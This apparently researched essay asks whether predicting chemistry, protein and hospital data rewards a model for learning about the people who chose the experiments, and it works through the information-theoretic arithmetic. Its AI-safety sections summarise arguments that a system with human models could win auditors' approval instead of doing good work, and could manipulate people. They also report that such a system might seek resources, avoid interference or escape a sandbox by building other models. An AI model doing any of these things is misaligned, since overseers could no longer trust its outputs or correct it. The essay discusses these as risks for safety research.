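# Does predicting scientific data reward a model for modeling the scientists who chose the experiments?

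## Human choices in scientific data and the case for AI without models of people

A scientific dataset records experiments or observations. Developers use these datasets to teach machine-learning models, for example, how chemicals react or how materials behave. People, here called the choosers, decided which experiments to run, which instruments and units to use, and what to write down or publish. Their decisions leave patterns in the data, so a model that learns to predict the data may also learn something about the choosers along with the chemistry or physics. This possibility matters to some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because they have proposed building powerful scientific systems that know as little as possible about human beings.

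### The decisions in one record

A US patent describes how a chemist turned lithocholic acid, a bile acid, into an ester. The chemist dissolved 25.1 grams of the acid in methanol, added a solution of hydrogen chloride and stirred the mixture overnight at room temperature. Washing and drying left 25.7 grams of a white solid, which the patent reports as 97% of the most that the starting material could have produced (the yield). In *Extracting structured data from organic synthesis procedures*, Ai, Meng and colleagues (2024) used patent procedures like this one to train a language model to convert chemists' prose into database entries. Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, displays the text of this procedure beside its database entry.

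Methanol would form esters with thousands of other acids, but the chemist picked this one for a purpose. One clue to that purpose is the citation of a 2004 paper on molecules that steer lipoproteins, the particles that carry fat in the blood, to the liver. The chemist also chose the reagents. Another chemist in the same collection makes a methyl ester by boiling the mixture with sulfuric acid for five hours. "Overnight" is the time between one working day and the next, and probably has little to do with how long the reaction needs. The database field for reaction time takes a number, so whoever wrote the conversion software had "overnight" recorded as eight hours, plus or minus eight hours.

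The chemist weighed the purified solid on a balance to find the yield, while other chemists estimate it from a spectrum. Kearnes, Maser and colleagues, who designed the format of these entries, warn in *The Open Reaction Database* (2021) that yields from automated screening may be no more than relative peak areas on an instrument's trace. Their format takes units from a fixed list. It also has no good place for a reaction that starts on ice and warms up over several hours. According to the database's documentation, the temperature field for such a reaction must hold either 0 °C or room temperature. Someone calculated the 97% yield, but the masses in the record imply about 99%. In another table on Hugging Face, a run of reactions has temperatures of 100, 110, 130, 140 and 150 °C, because people set heaters to round numbers. The highest temperature in that table is about 30,100 °C, which is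 presumably an error by a person or a program.

People also choose which reactions to report. Kearnes and colleagues list 1,771,017 reactions that software extracted from US patents, each of which an applicant thought worth including. *Open Data, Open Source and Open Standards in chemistry* (2011) describes most reaction databases as covering only experiments that the literature reports as successes. *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* compares several sources and finds higher yields in academic and patent datasets than in those from electronic laboratory notebooks, where chemists may also record failures. The Open Reaction Database's format, described in *The Schema*, has a section for who performed the experiment and where, so some records name the people who made these choices.

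### Training by prediction

To train a model on such records, developers hide part of a record and have the model assign a probability to each value the hidden part could take. The prediction loss measures how poorly those probabilities match the actual value. Training software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce this loss, and repeats the process over the whole dataset, often many times.

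A common penalty is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded value. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is zero if the model gave the recorded value a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits for 1/8, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

After a reaction, chemists commonly dry the liquid extract with a salt. Some patent records list sodium sulfate and others magnesium sulfate. Suppose that magnesium sulfate appears in 80% of the records and sodium sulfate in the rest. A model that gives each salt a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit per record. A model that gives magnesium sulfate 80% has a loss of 0.32 bits when it appears and 2.32 bits when it doesn't, for an average of 0.72. An overconfident model that gives magnesium sulfate 99% averages 1.34 bits, which is worse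 than giving each salt 50%. The average loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the real frequency.

The formula doesn't distinguish patterns in chemistry from patterns in chemists' behavior. Either salt usually works, so the 80% would mostly reflect what stockrooms carry and how chemists were trained. A model still saves 0.28 bits per record by learning this preference.

### The case against human models

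Saving a fraction of a bit on drying salts is surely harmless by itself. The worry is about much more capable systems. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar, of the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave several reasons to be wary of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level abilities or better, around human models. A human model here is a representation inside an AI system that predicts what people believe, want or do. They had in mind mainly models of human approval and judgment, which they distinguished from what people would want on reflection.

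Their first concern is independent audits. Suppose engineers ask an AI system to design the transit network of a new city, test it on invented city data, and like the result. If the system has a lot of information about transit and little about people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it also contains a model of what people approve of, the design may be better at winning the engineers' approval than at serving the city. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The more mutual information the system's outputs share with the auditors' judgment, the less useful an audit is. Even without human models, engineers who throw out bad-looking designs and repair the system will drift, over many rounds, toward designs that look good to them but aren't. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that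 pressure to be weaker than one that operates inside the system's own search.

This argument is weaker for chemistry than for transit, because a chemist can check a predicted yield by running the reaction and weighing the product, and the weight doesn't depend on what anyone hoped for. The argument is somewhat stronger where tests are slow or expensive and people instead judge a prediction by whether it looks right.

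If a programming error leaves a system pursuing some objective without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the objective were something like puzzle solving than anything close to human preferences. If an error reverses the sign on a measure of what people want, the system works toward what they most dislike. A faulty system with a good model of human psychology is also better able to manipulate people, since it can infer which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. And if a system accurately encodes its owners' values and acts to satisfy them, outsiders can gain by threatening those values.

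The remaining two arguments depend more on the model resembling a person. The first concerns "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation. A sufficiently detailed model of a human might be such a being. The second is that, because people pursue goals, detailed models of them might give rise to unexpected agents, which are parts of the system that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling makes this slightly more likely.

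The four arguments require very different amounts of knowledge about people. Nobody can manipulate a chemist just by knowing how often chemists use magnesium sulfate, but someone could with a model of what chemists hope to find and what they will believe when they see it. It is hard to say where a statistical pattern in chemists' choices becomes a model of chemists.

Kumar and Garrabrant didn't regard their case as decisive. They noted that it is unclear how to make good use of a system that knows nothing about people, since someone would first have to specify every useful task precisely, without referring to human wishes. Modeling people may also be the best way to perform well at many tasks. Avoiding human models would also limit oversight, because feedback on how a system reasons, as opposed to whether its answers are correct, carries a lot of information about the people who give it.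 Keeping that information out means giving up some of the feedback. They advised deciding early whether to model people, because they thought it should be done very well or not at all.

### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described how developers might build an AI that doesn't model people at all. They would train this "STEM AI" only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine what goes on inside a model, to check that it reasons only about those subjects. The hope is that the system could solve hard technical problems, such as protein folding, but would be far less able to trick people than one with complex models of human behavior.

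Hubinger thought that a STEM AI that did as well as possible on its training objective would probably have goals that put it at odds with humans, because acquiring resources and avoiding interference help with almost any task. The proposal therefore relies on training never producing such a system. The sandbox doesn't guarantee this, since a model that considers only permitted problems could still create other models that consider more. Hubinger suggested that developers could also try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to achieve an objective, or make sure that any such search ignores the longer-term consequences of its outputs. He hoped that leaving out human models would make either condition easier to enforce.

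The other problem is that a STEM AI would have limited uses. Purely technical work could bring enormous economic benefits and cure major illnesses, but a STEM AI couldn't help align other AI systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on not thinking about humans. Hubinger worried that it might speed up technology, including the technology for building more AI, without improving the understanding of alignment.

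The case for AI without models of people assumes that technical problems contain no information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant had already questioned this, writing that even seemingly "independent" tasks "leak at least a little information about their origins in human ...". An abstract puzzle, for example, contains information about its designer. They suggested that a system that learns in a virtual environment generated by a program would be much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video. Experimental data falls between these two cases, because people chose the experiments but nature produced the results.

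### The question

Write *x* for the description of an experiment and *r* for the recorded result. A model that predicts the whole record gives it a probability of *p(x)* times *p(r|x)*, where *p(r|x)* is the probability of the result given the experiment. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the log loss has two parts:

−log *p(x)* − log *p(r|x)*

The first part is the choice term, the loss from predicting which experiment somebody ran. The second is the result term, the loss from predicting what they recorded once the experiment is known. If a model gave the lithocholic acid experiment a probability of 1/1024 and the 97% yield a probability of 1/4, its loss would be 10 bits for the choice and 2 bits for the result.

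The question is then whether the loss itself rewards learning about the people who chose the experiments, and whether developers can change the data so that it doesn't. The choice term does reward this, because people made the choice and knowing about them helps to predict it, by an amount we can measure with information theory. The result term is harder, because one might expect the result to depend only on nature once the experiment is fixed.

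Today's leading general models learn from vast amounts of human text, so they will contain models of people whatever anyone does to the chemistry data. The question matters mainly for specialized scientific models and for proposed systems that developers would restrict on purpose. Not all such proposals try to exclude models of people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world, including human behavior, without pursuing goals in it. But the paper also mentions restricting a system's knowledge to a single domain as one way to reduce risk. How much this helps depends partly on what the domain's data contains.

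FlowER, which Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025) built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a specialized model of this kind. It treats a chemical reaction as a redistribution of electrons, and its design guarantees that no atoms appear or vanish. It works on a bond-electron matrix, a table that keeps track of the electrons in a set of molecules, instead of words, as MGHPCC's *flower ai for predicting chemical reactions* describes. But its training data came from more than a million reactions in US patents. According to MIT's *A new generative AI approach to predicting chemical reactions*, that data lacks certain metals and some kinds of catalytic reaction. Those metals do react, so the gap comes from what people patented or what the compilers kept.

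A model that predicts the products from given starting materials has no choice term in its loss, which removes the easy reward for modeling the chemist. But human choices also affect the recorded results. Patents often call the outcome "the desired product" or "the title compound", and in the second Hugging Face table the products are flagged as desired. A flask may contain several products, and if the record lists only the one the chemist wanted, predicting the record partly means predicting what the chemist wanted.

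The same difficulty arises with yields. The second table contains four runs of one reaction, which joins a chlorine-containing ring compound to the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. Two of the write-ups begin with the same phrase about adding a palladium-binding compound called Xantphos, and those runs yielded 76% and 62%. The other two share a different wording, about having "purged this stirred mixture" with nitrogen, and those runs yielded 46% and 41%. Four runs are too few to prove anything, especially since their scales ranged from 2 to 10 grams, one was hotter than the rest, and the wording may reflect a real difference in the order of adding the ingredients. Still, a model training on these four records would lower its result term by using clues about who seems to have written them up. Deleting the prose would remove that clue but leave the scale and the temperature, which the same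 people chose.

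## How much prediction error can be saved by knowing the choosers

In any dataset, the loss on a whole record, −log *p(x, r)*, splits into a term for the choice of experiment and a term for the result. A particular model is scored on both terms only if its developers have it predict both the choice and the result.

### Which models pay the choice term

A generative model predicts each piece of a record from the pieces before it. If the description of the experiment comes first, the losses on its pieces add up to the choice term, and the losses on the rest add up to the result term. Putting the result first doesn't change an ideal predictor's total loss, which is then −log *p(r)* for the result plus −log *p(x|r)* for the experiment. Guessing which experiment gave a 97% yield still takes some knowledge of which experiments chemists run.

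A masked model predicts hidden pieces of its input from everything around them. In the standard recipe, the training software picks 15% of the pieces at random, then blanks out 80% of these, replaces 10% with random substitutes and leaves 10% alone. The model has to recover the originals. In a chemistry record, the hidden piece is sometimes the solvent, which a chemist chose, and sometimes the yield, so the model's prediction error includes mistakes about both choices and results.

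The masked losses don't add up to −log *p(x, r)*, however. Suppose a record gives the starting acid twice, by name and by formula. A masked model can infer the hidden copy from the visible one, so it has almost no loss on either, while a generative model incurs the full loss on whichever comes first. For this reason, *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* (Gordon, Lu and Abbeel, 2025) scores sequences with a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. This is the average log probability that the model gives to the true values when each position is hidden in turn.

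A supervised model, like the reaction-product models described earlier, receives the experiment as input, so its loss includes only the result term. Developers can do the same with a generative model by giving it the description as input and leaving the description out of the loss. People's choices still affect such a model in one way, because training reduces the average loss over the dataset. An experiment that chemists ran a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one they ran once, so a model with limited capacity will be most accurate on the kinds of experiments people ran most often.

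### What the chooser's name is worth

Let *C* stand for the chooser, who might be a person, a laboratory or a company. Compare two ideal predictors, one of which learns *C* along with each record while the other doesn't. The difference between their average losses is the mutual information between the record and the chooser, and it splits the same way as the loss:

*I(X,R;C)* = *I(X;C)* + *I(R;C|X)*

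The capital letters refer to experiments and results across the whole dataset. Knowing the chooser saves an average of *I(X;C)* bits on the choice term and, for a predictor that already has the description of the experiment, an average of *I(R;C|X)* bits on the result term.

In the drying-salt example, magnesium sulfate appears in 80% of records, and a model that gives it a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.72 bits. Suppose half the records come from a laboratory that always uses magnesium sulfate and half from one that uses it 60% of the time. A model that uses each laboratory's own rate has no loss on records from the first and an average loss of 0.97 bits on records from the second, or 0.49 bits overall. Identifying the laboratory therefore reduces the loss by about 0.24 bits per record.

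Now suppose that both laboratories run one particular reaction equally often. One reports a yield above 70% in 80% of its runs and the other in only 40%, perhaps because they measure yield differently. Knowing the laboratory then saves about 0.12 bits in predicting whether the yield exceeds 70%, even though the experiment is already known. A supervised yield predictor could make only this second kind of saving. If the recorded result depended only on the recorded description, *I(R;C|X)* would be zero and the predictor would gain nothing from knowing the laboratory.

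On average, knowing the chooser can't save more bits per record than it takes to identify the chooser. With 1,000 equally productive chemists, the limit is about 10 bits, no matter how much their choices differ.

### When a model can collect the saving

Mutual information measures what it's worth to be told who the chooser was. Usually nobody tells the model. For an isolated record with no clues to its origin, the lowest average loss comes from averaging over all the choosers, weighted by how many records each contributed:

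*p(x, r)* = Σ *p(c)* *p(x, r|c)*, summed over choosers *c*

For the drying salts, this average is 80% and 20%. A model can learn these frequencies by counting salts, without representing the laboratories at all. A model that also represented both laboratories in detail would make the same prediction and have the same expected loss of 0.72 bits, so training would not reward the added detail.

That changes if the record reveals who chose the experiment. In the reaction data that Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) published with *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, each reaction number begins with the experimenter's initials, followed by a notebook page. A model that reads the initials first can use that person's habits to predict the rest of the record. The clues can also be much less obvious: if twenty fields each bear slight traces of the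 laboratory, the fields already seen help predict the others. No model could store a table of every combination of twenty fields, so a compact way to use these traces is to guess the laboratory and predict from its habits.

If the initials are part of the description, being told the chooser adds nothing and *I(R;C|X)* is zero, even though the model may be relying heavily on the initials to predict the result. The quantity to measure would then be how much worse the best prediction gets without the initials.

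Earlier records from the same source also make it useful to represent the chooser. Suppose a model sees *n* records from one chooser, whose habits stay fixed and whose records are otherwise unrelated. Compared with predicting each record in isolation, an ideal predictor that uses the earlier ones saves a total of

*n* × *I(X,R;C)* − *I*(all *n* records; *C*)

The amount subtracted is the extra prediction error from having to infer who the chooser is. For a single record it cancels the saving exactly, which is the result above. The first part keeps growing with every record, but the amount subtracted never exceeds the number of bits needed to name the chooser, which is 1 bit for the two laboratories. Over 100 records, knowing the laboratory from the start would save about 24 bits on the choice of salt, and a predictor that has to infer it still saves more than 22. One record with sodium sulfate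 is enough to identify the laboratory, and ten records in a row with magnesium sulfate make it 99.4% likely that they came from the laboratory that uses nothing else.

Trained models make heavy use of related material in their input, at least in biology. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, tested ESM2, a masked model from Meta that predicts amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They pasted a copy of a protein segment after the original and hid one position at a time. The model's uncertainty almost vanished, even for random strings of amino acids that no organism makes. In one segment the hidden amino acid was tryptophan, which the model had ranked among the likely candidates. When the researchers changed the corresponding position in the copy to lysine, a chemically poor fit,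 the model predicted lysine with near certainty. The copy helped even when it differed from the original at half its positions.

This depended on the model's design. A model built on convolutions, which combine nearby positions, resolved its uncertainty completely only for repeated units shorter than about 70 amino acids, and a long-context model of another type never did. Looking up a copy is also much simpler than inferring a laboratory's habits from its past work. The experiment is an analogy, since it involves no choosers.

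### The cost of naming an amine

The choice term can be calculated for real data. Chemists use amines, which are nitrogen-containing organic molecules, as templates around which metal oxide crystals form. Jia and colleagues found 415 different amines in 5,010 published crystal structures. Of these amines, 70 account for 3,947 structures, or 79%, and the other 345 account for the remaining 1,063. The paper doesn't convert these counts into bits, so the arithmetic below is added here.

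A predictor given only the list of 415 amines assigns each the same probability, so its loss is log₂ 415, or 8.70 bits, per structure. Suppose it is also given which 70 amines are popular and how often a structure uses one of them. When the amine is popular, the loss is 0.34 bits for the group plus 6.13 bits for the choice among the 70, or 6.47 bits in total. When the amine is unpopular, the loss is 2.24 bits for the group plus 8.43 bits for the choice among the other 345, or 10.67 bits in total. This is higher than the loss from a uniform guess, but only 21% of structures use an unpopular amine.

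| What the predictor knows | Average cost per structure |
|---|---|
| The list of 415 amines | 8.70 bits |
| The list, the 70 popular amines and their combined share | 7.36 bits |

Knowing which amines are popular saves about 1.3 bits per structure, or roughly 6,700 bits over the whole collection. Listing those 70 of the 415 amines takes about 270 bits, once. The model needs only this list, which doesn't record whether chemists favored those amines because a supervisor recommended them, because an earlier paper used them or because they were already on the shelf. A predictor with the frequency of every amine would save more, since popularity also varies a good deal within each group, but the frequencies wouldn't record the chemists' reasons either.

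The result doesn't depend much on the exact size of the collection, because the calculation uses only the 79% share and the sizes of the two groups. The paper's methods section gives a total of 4,152 metal oxides after exclusions, without reconciling it with the 5,010. The calculation also treats each structure as one choice of amine, although some structures contain several.

The saving depends more on the starting point. The 415 amines are those that appear in at least one published structure, so the list already reflects chemists' choices. If the uniform guess had ranged over a supplier's catalog of 10,000 amines, its error would have been 13.3 bits, and the same knowledge would have reduced it by 5.9 bits. Jia and colleagues found in randomized experiments that the popular amines crystallized no better than the others, so their popularity doesn't seem to reflect a natural advantage.

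These 1.3 bits come from the habits of chemists as a group, and any model whose loss includes the choice term can save them using isolated records. The mutual information *I(X;C)* would be a further saving from knowing which laboratory made a given crystal. Nobody can calculate it from the published totals, because they don't break the amines down by laboratory. It is at most 7.36 bits, the amount left to be saved, and would approach that only if each laboratory used barely more than one amine.

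### Protein models and the species people sequenced

Protein language models are a much larger case. They learn from databases of amino-acid sequences the way text models learn from sentences. Although evolution produced the natural sequences, people decided which organisms to sequence. According to the review *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* (2025), public databases overrepresent standard laboratory organisms, pathogens, humans and protein families that are easy to test.

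Protein designers often use a model's likelihood, the probability it gives to a sequence, as a rough guide to whether the protein would work. In *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, Ding and Steinhardt (2024) asked what else affects this likelihood. Many species have their own version of the same protein, so species can be compared on the same kind of protein. Ding and Steinhardt used the likelihoods to give each species an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players from the results of their games. A species wins a game when the model gives its version of the protein a higher likelihood than another species' version.

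Some species scored systematically higher whatever the protein. According to Valence Labs' summary of the paper, species explained between 26% and 69% of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein. Much of the bias came from how unequally the databases represent species. Because a model can also learn about a species from its relatives, Ding and Steinhardt counted the relatives' sequences too, giving less weight to more distant relatives. This accounted for more of the bias than counting only the species' own sequences.

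Because of this bias, when designers use likelihood to improve a protein from a poorly sampled species, the changes tend to make it more like the versions found in well-sampled species. That can remove the adaptations that made the protein interesting, such as heat tolerance.

Here the experiment *x* is a decision to sequence a certain protein from a certain species, and the result *r* is the sequence. The model usually sees only the sequence. If the sequence makes its species obvious, the sequence's probability is roughly the species' share of the database times the probability of that sequence within the species, so the likelihood includes the choice term. That term would add 6.6 fewer bits of prediction error for a species with 1% of the records than for one with 0.01%, but over a protein of 300 amino acids, the difference is only 0.02 bits per amino acid.

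A masked model should incur hardly any of this error, because it sees the other 299 amino acids whenever it predicts one and can infer a lot from them about where the protein comes from. Tule, Foley and Bodén (2025), in *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?*, tested several models on 114 sets of related proteins and found that the largest ESM2 model tended to be best at recovering evolutionary relationships from the sequences. Yet ESM2 shows the species bias too. Much of the bias therefore probably arises because a model trains more on well-sampled species and their relatives, and so predicts them better.

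Other work fits this explanation. Avasthi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogenies and biological foundation models*, describe tests in which the developers of the protein model ProGen3 varied how strictly they removed near-duplicates from its training data. Looser filtering gave a lower loss than strict filtering, and the gap grew as the test sequences became more similar to the training data, from 0.076 at 30% similarity to 0.329 at 90%. Gordon and colleagues estimated how much individual training sequences contributed to the likelihoods of four well-known proteins. A small number contributed far more than the rest, and an ordinary search for related sequences found many of them.

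Gordon and colleagues also extended the finding from species to individual proteins. They used 217 experiments in which biologists made many mutated versions of a protein and measured how well each worked. Models ranked the mutations poorly when the original protein had a low likelihood. Rankings improved as the likelihood rose, but in the larger models they got worse again at the highest likelihoods. Extra training on related sequences improved the rankings for proteins with low likelihoods but worsened them for proteins with high likelihoods.

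Evolution causes some of this unevenness. Avasthi and colleagues calculated the likelihood of every human gene under Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and found that older genes had higher likelihoods. They attribute this to older genes having had more time to spread into many species, which makes them appear more often in any broad collection of genomes. Some sequences would therefore be more common than others even if people chose organisms to sequence at random.

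The problem persists in newer models. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, studied viral proteins, which are scarce in the training data. They found a main direction inside the ESM models that runs from well-predicted cellular proteins, through viral proteins, to shuffled and random sequences. This range was shorter in larger models, but it shrank much more for some virus families than for others.

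Changing the type of data has a bigger effect. *Decoding the physicochemical basis of taxonomy preferences in protein design models* (2025) compared six model designs. After accounting for measurable properties of the proteins, the organism a protein came from still explained 19 to 25% of the variation in scores for models that use only sequences, but under 3% for models that also use the protein's three-dimensional structure. However, the structure-based models favored compact, stable proteins, which are overrepresented among known structures because they are easier to study.

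## When the choice of an experiment predicts its result

Chemists usually run a reaction because they have reason to think it will work. If the dataset leaves out that reason, the fact that they ran the reaction is evidence about the result, and how strong that evidence is depends on how much they knew. A model can then reduce its result term by learning about the chemists, even if they all measure and record results the same way.

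### Ignorable and informative choice

Statisticians worked out when such choices matter while studying missing data. A dataset lacks the results of experiments that nobody ran, and the people who chose the experiments determined which results are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which a Bayesian analysis can ignore the process that made data missing, and Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017) restate them in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets*. The data must be "missing at random", which means that, given the observed data, whether a value is missing doesn't depend on what the value is. The parameters of the missing-data process must also be "distinct" from those of the thing under study, so that knowing how people choose experiments would tell us nothing about nature before we see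 the data.

Suppose a chemist picks a solvent by looking only at the starting materials, which the dataset lists. The choice is ignorable, meaning it reveals nothing about the result beyond what the dataset already records. Now suppose the chemist picks the solvent because a small trial the day before, which nobody wrote down, turned the right color. That choice is informative, because it depends on something the chemist knew about the likely result that isn't in the dataset. If the chemist had entered the trial in the dataset, the same choice would have been ignorable.

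Distinctness fails if, for example, chemists often use a catalyst because they know from decades of experience that it works. A model could then infer something about the catalyst from its popularity alone.

### Whether an experimenter's intentions matter

Deciding when to stop is also a choice about which experiments to run, and statisticians have long argued over whether that choice should affect the conclusions they draw from the data. Suppose two chemists each run a reaction ten times and get seven successes and three failures, with a failure on the last run. One had planned to do ten runs, and the other had planned to stop at the third failure.

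A classical test calculates how often results at least this good would occur if the reaction succeeded half the time. That depends on what else could have happened under the plan, so the figure is 17% for the chemist who planned ten runs and 9% for the one who planned to stop at the third failure. A Bayesian analysis treats the two chemists alike, because the probability of their exact sequence of results is θ⁷(1−θ)³ under either plan, where θ is the true success rate.

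In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the record of a discussion among statisticians, Peter Armitage accepted that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule. He counted this against Bayesian methods, though Leonard Savage and others saw it as an advantage. Armitage worried about investigators who deliberately stop once the data have moved far enough from some hypothesis. Someone who keeps collecting data until the results look significant will eventually succeed, even if there is no real effect.

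The Bayesians are right about "noninformative" stopping rules, such as those that depend only on results already in the record. The choice to stop is then ignorable because it adds nothing to those results. Armitage was also right that the stopping rule affects how often a procedure misleads people. Backe (1999), in *The likelihood principle and the reliability of experiments*, argues that the rule is therefore worth knowing when judging an experiment in advance, and that Bayesians too should find some rules unacceptable.

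Both sides agree that a stopping rule matters if it reflects private knowledge. A chemist who plans one run of a reaction probably expects it to work, while one who plans a hundred probably expects trouble. If the dataset doesn't include the chemist's reasons, the number of runs planned is evidence about the result.

A model that minimizes log loss should treat the two chemists with ten runs much as a Bayesian would. Its best prediction for the result of an eleventh run is the same whichever plan produced the first ten. Knowing the plan only helps it predict whether there will be an eleventh run, which is part of the choice term.

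### An expert and a novice

When the choice of an experiment carries information about its result, knowing about the chooser can help a model predict the result even if it doesn't help predict the choice. Let *Z* be a hidden fact about a batch of starting material, such as whether it contains traces of water, that is true half the time. Option A succeeds with probability 0.8 if *Z* is true and 0.2 if it isn't. For option B, these probabilities are reversed. An expert, who can usually tell whether *Z* is true, picks the better option 90% of the time, while a novice picks without knowing whether *Z* is true. The dataset records the option and whether it succeeded, but not *Z*.

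The expert succeeds 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74), and the novice succeeds 50% of the time. If each contributes half the records, the pooled success rate is 62%.

| Source of the records | Success rate | Lowest average loss on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 74% | 0.827 bits |
| Novice | 50% | 1 bit |
| Both, with the chooser unknown | 62% | 0.958 bits |

A predictor that knows who chose each experiment has an average loss of 0.913 bits, so knowing the chooser lowers the loss by about 0.045 bits per record. All of this reduction is in the result term, because the expert and the novice each pick option A half the time, and knowing which of them chose doesn't help predict the option. A supervised model has no choice term, but it could still get the full reduction if something in its input revealed the chooser. If the option were picked at random, both people would succeed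 half the time, and knowing who they were wouldn't lower the loss.

Recording *Z* would also make the choice ignorable. The better option succeeds 80% of the time whoever picks it, so the loss on the result would fall to 0.722 bits and the chooser's name wouldn't reduce it further. But if a generative model is given *Z* before it predicts the option, the chooser's name would now reduce its loss on the choice term by about 0.147 bits, because the expert picks the better option much more often than the novice does. This reward for modeling the chooser is larger than the one removed from the result term by recording more of what the expert knew.

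The number of bits saved in predicting the result also depends on how much expertise matters. If the right option always worked, the wrong one never worked, and the expert always knew which was right, knowing who chose would save 0.311 bits per record.

### Conditional and imposed experiments

Option A succeeds 74% of the time when the expert chooses it. If a manager ordered the expert to use option A on every batch, it would succeed only 50% of the time. The chemistry would be the same, but the choice would no longer carry any information about the batch.

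In the notation of causal inference, *p(r|x)* is the probability of a result given that somebody chose experiment *x*, and *p(r|do(x))* is its probability if someone imposed *x* regardless of the circumstances. With a hidden fact *z*, the two are:

*p(r|x)* = Σ *p(r|x,z)* *p(z|x)*

*p(r|do(x))* = Σ *p(r|x,z)* *p(z)*

Both formulas sum over the possible values of *z*. The only difference is that the first uses *p(z|x)*, the probability of the hidden fact given the choice, and the second uses *p(z)*. *Z* is 90% likely to be true if the expert chose option A, but 50% likely if the manager imposed it. When a choice is ignorable, the two formulas agree once both account for the rest of the record.

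A model trained with log loss on human-chosen data learns *p(r|x)*, because the lowest loss comes from matching the success rate among the experiments people chose to run. On the expert's records, predicting a 74% chance of success gives an average loss of 0.827 bits. Predicting 50%, the correct answer for an imposed experiment, gives a loss of 1 bit, so training would push the model away from it. More records from the same expert would only make the model more certain of 74%.

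This matters when someone uses the model to evaluate experiments that no expert would have chosen. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzes an extreme case, in which a model trained on an expert's behavior makes the choices itself. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is, so every box opened in the training data contains a prize. The model doesn't know, so it picks a box at random, and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. It makes this error, which the paper calls a self-delusion, because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if the expert had made the choice.

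They also simulated a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An imperfect expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model of this expert then played 20 rounds without being told which machine was best. When the model treated its own picks as evidence of which machine was best, it mostly played a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of these, it chose the same poor machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. When the model treated its picks as imposed and learned only from the payouts, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

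The model got stuck because it treated its own picks as if the expert had made them. The expert is six times as likely to pick a machine if it is the best one, and a pull that pays nothing is three times as likely if the machine isn't the best. A pick by the expert followed by a losing pull therefore doubles the odds that the machine is the best. That inference is sound when the expert made the pick, because the expert probably had a reason for it, but not when the model did.

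Ortega and colleagues proposed letting the model act during training while an expert shows what they would have done in the same situation. They considered it an open problem to avoid the problem using only recordings of experts. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of actions and outcomes wouldn't be enough, since hidden reasons would still have influenced how often each sequence occurred. They also pointed out that the errors should be small where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

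### Laboratory tests as evidence about patients

Hospital records are useful for studying informative choice because they record both when a doctor ordered a test and what it found. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006. They asked how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later.

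They first used only the fact that a doctor had ordered a test, ignoring its result. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that ordering the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the tests, or 86%. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine checkups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive.

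Agniel and colleagues then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's last test of the same kind. The result or the timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). When they instead predicted whether patients would return to the hospital within 30 days, timing was better for 56 of 70 tests.

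The white blood cell count shows how large the effect can be. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. At 4 pm, survival was higher even among patients with abnormal counts, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The time between tests was also informative. Among patients with a normal count less than a day after a previous test, 78.9% survived, compared with 97.4% of those with a low count and 95.3% of those with a high count after a gap of at least a year. A doctor's choice of when to test reveals how sick a patient is likely to be, but testing everyone at 4 am would not make anyone sicker.

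The study doesn't show that timing would be as useful alongside a full medical record. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models, with one kind of test plus age, sex and race, so timing supplied much information that a fuller record might contain. Whether the patient was staying in the hospital explained some but not all of the association between the hour of the test and survival. Some tests also vary over the day for biological reasons. The advantage of timing came partly from repeated tests. When the models used only one test per patient, the numerical result was the best single predictor for 106 kinds of test, and the hour of the day was the best for 104.

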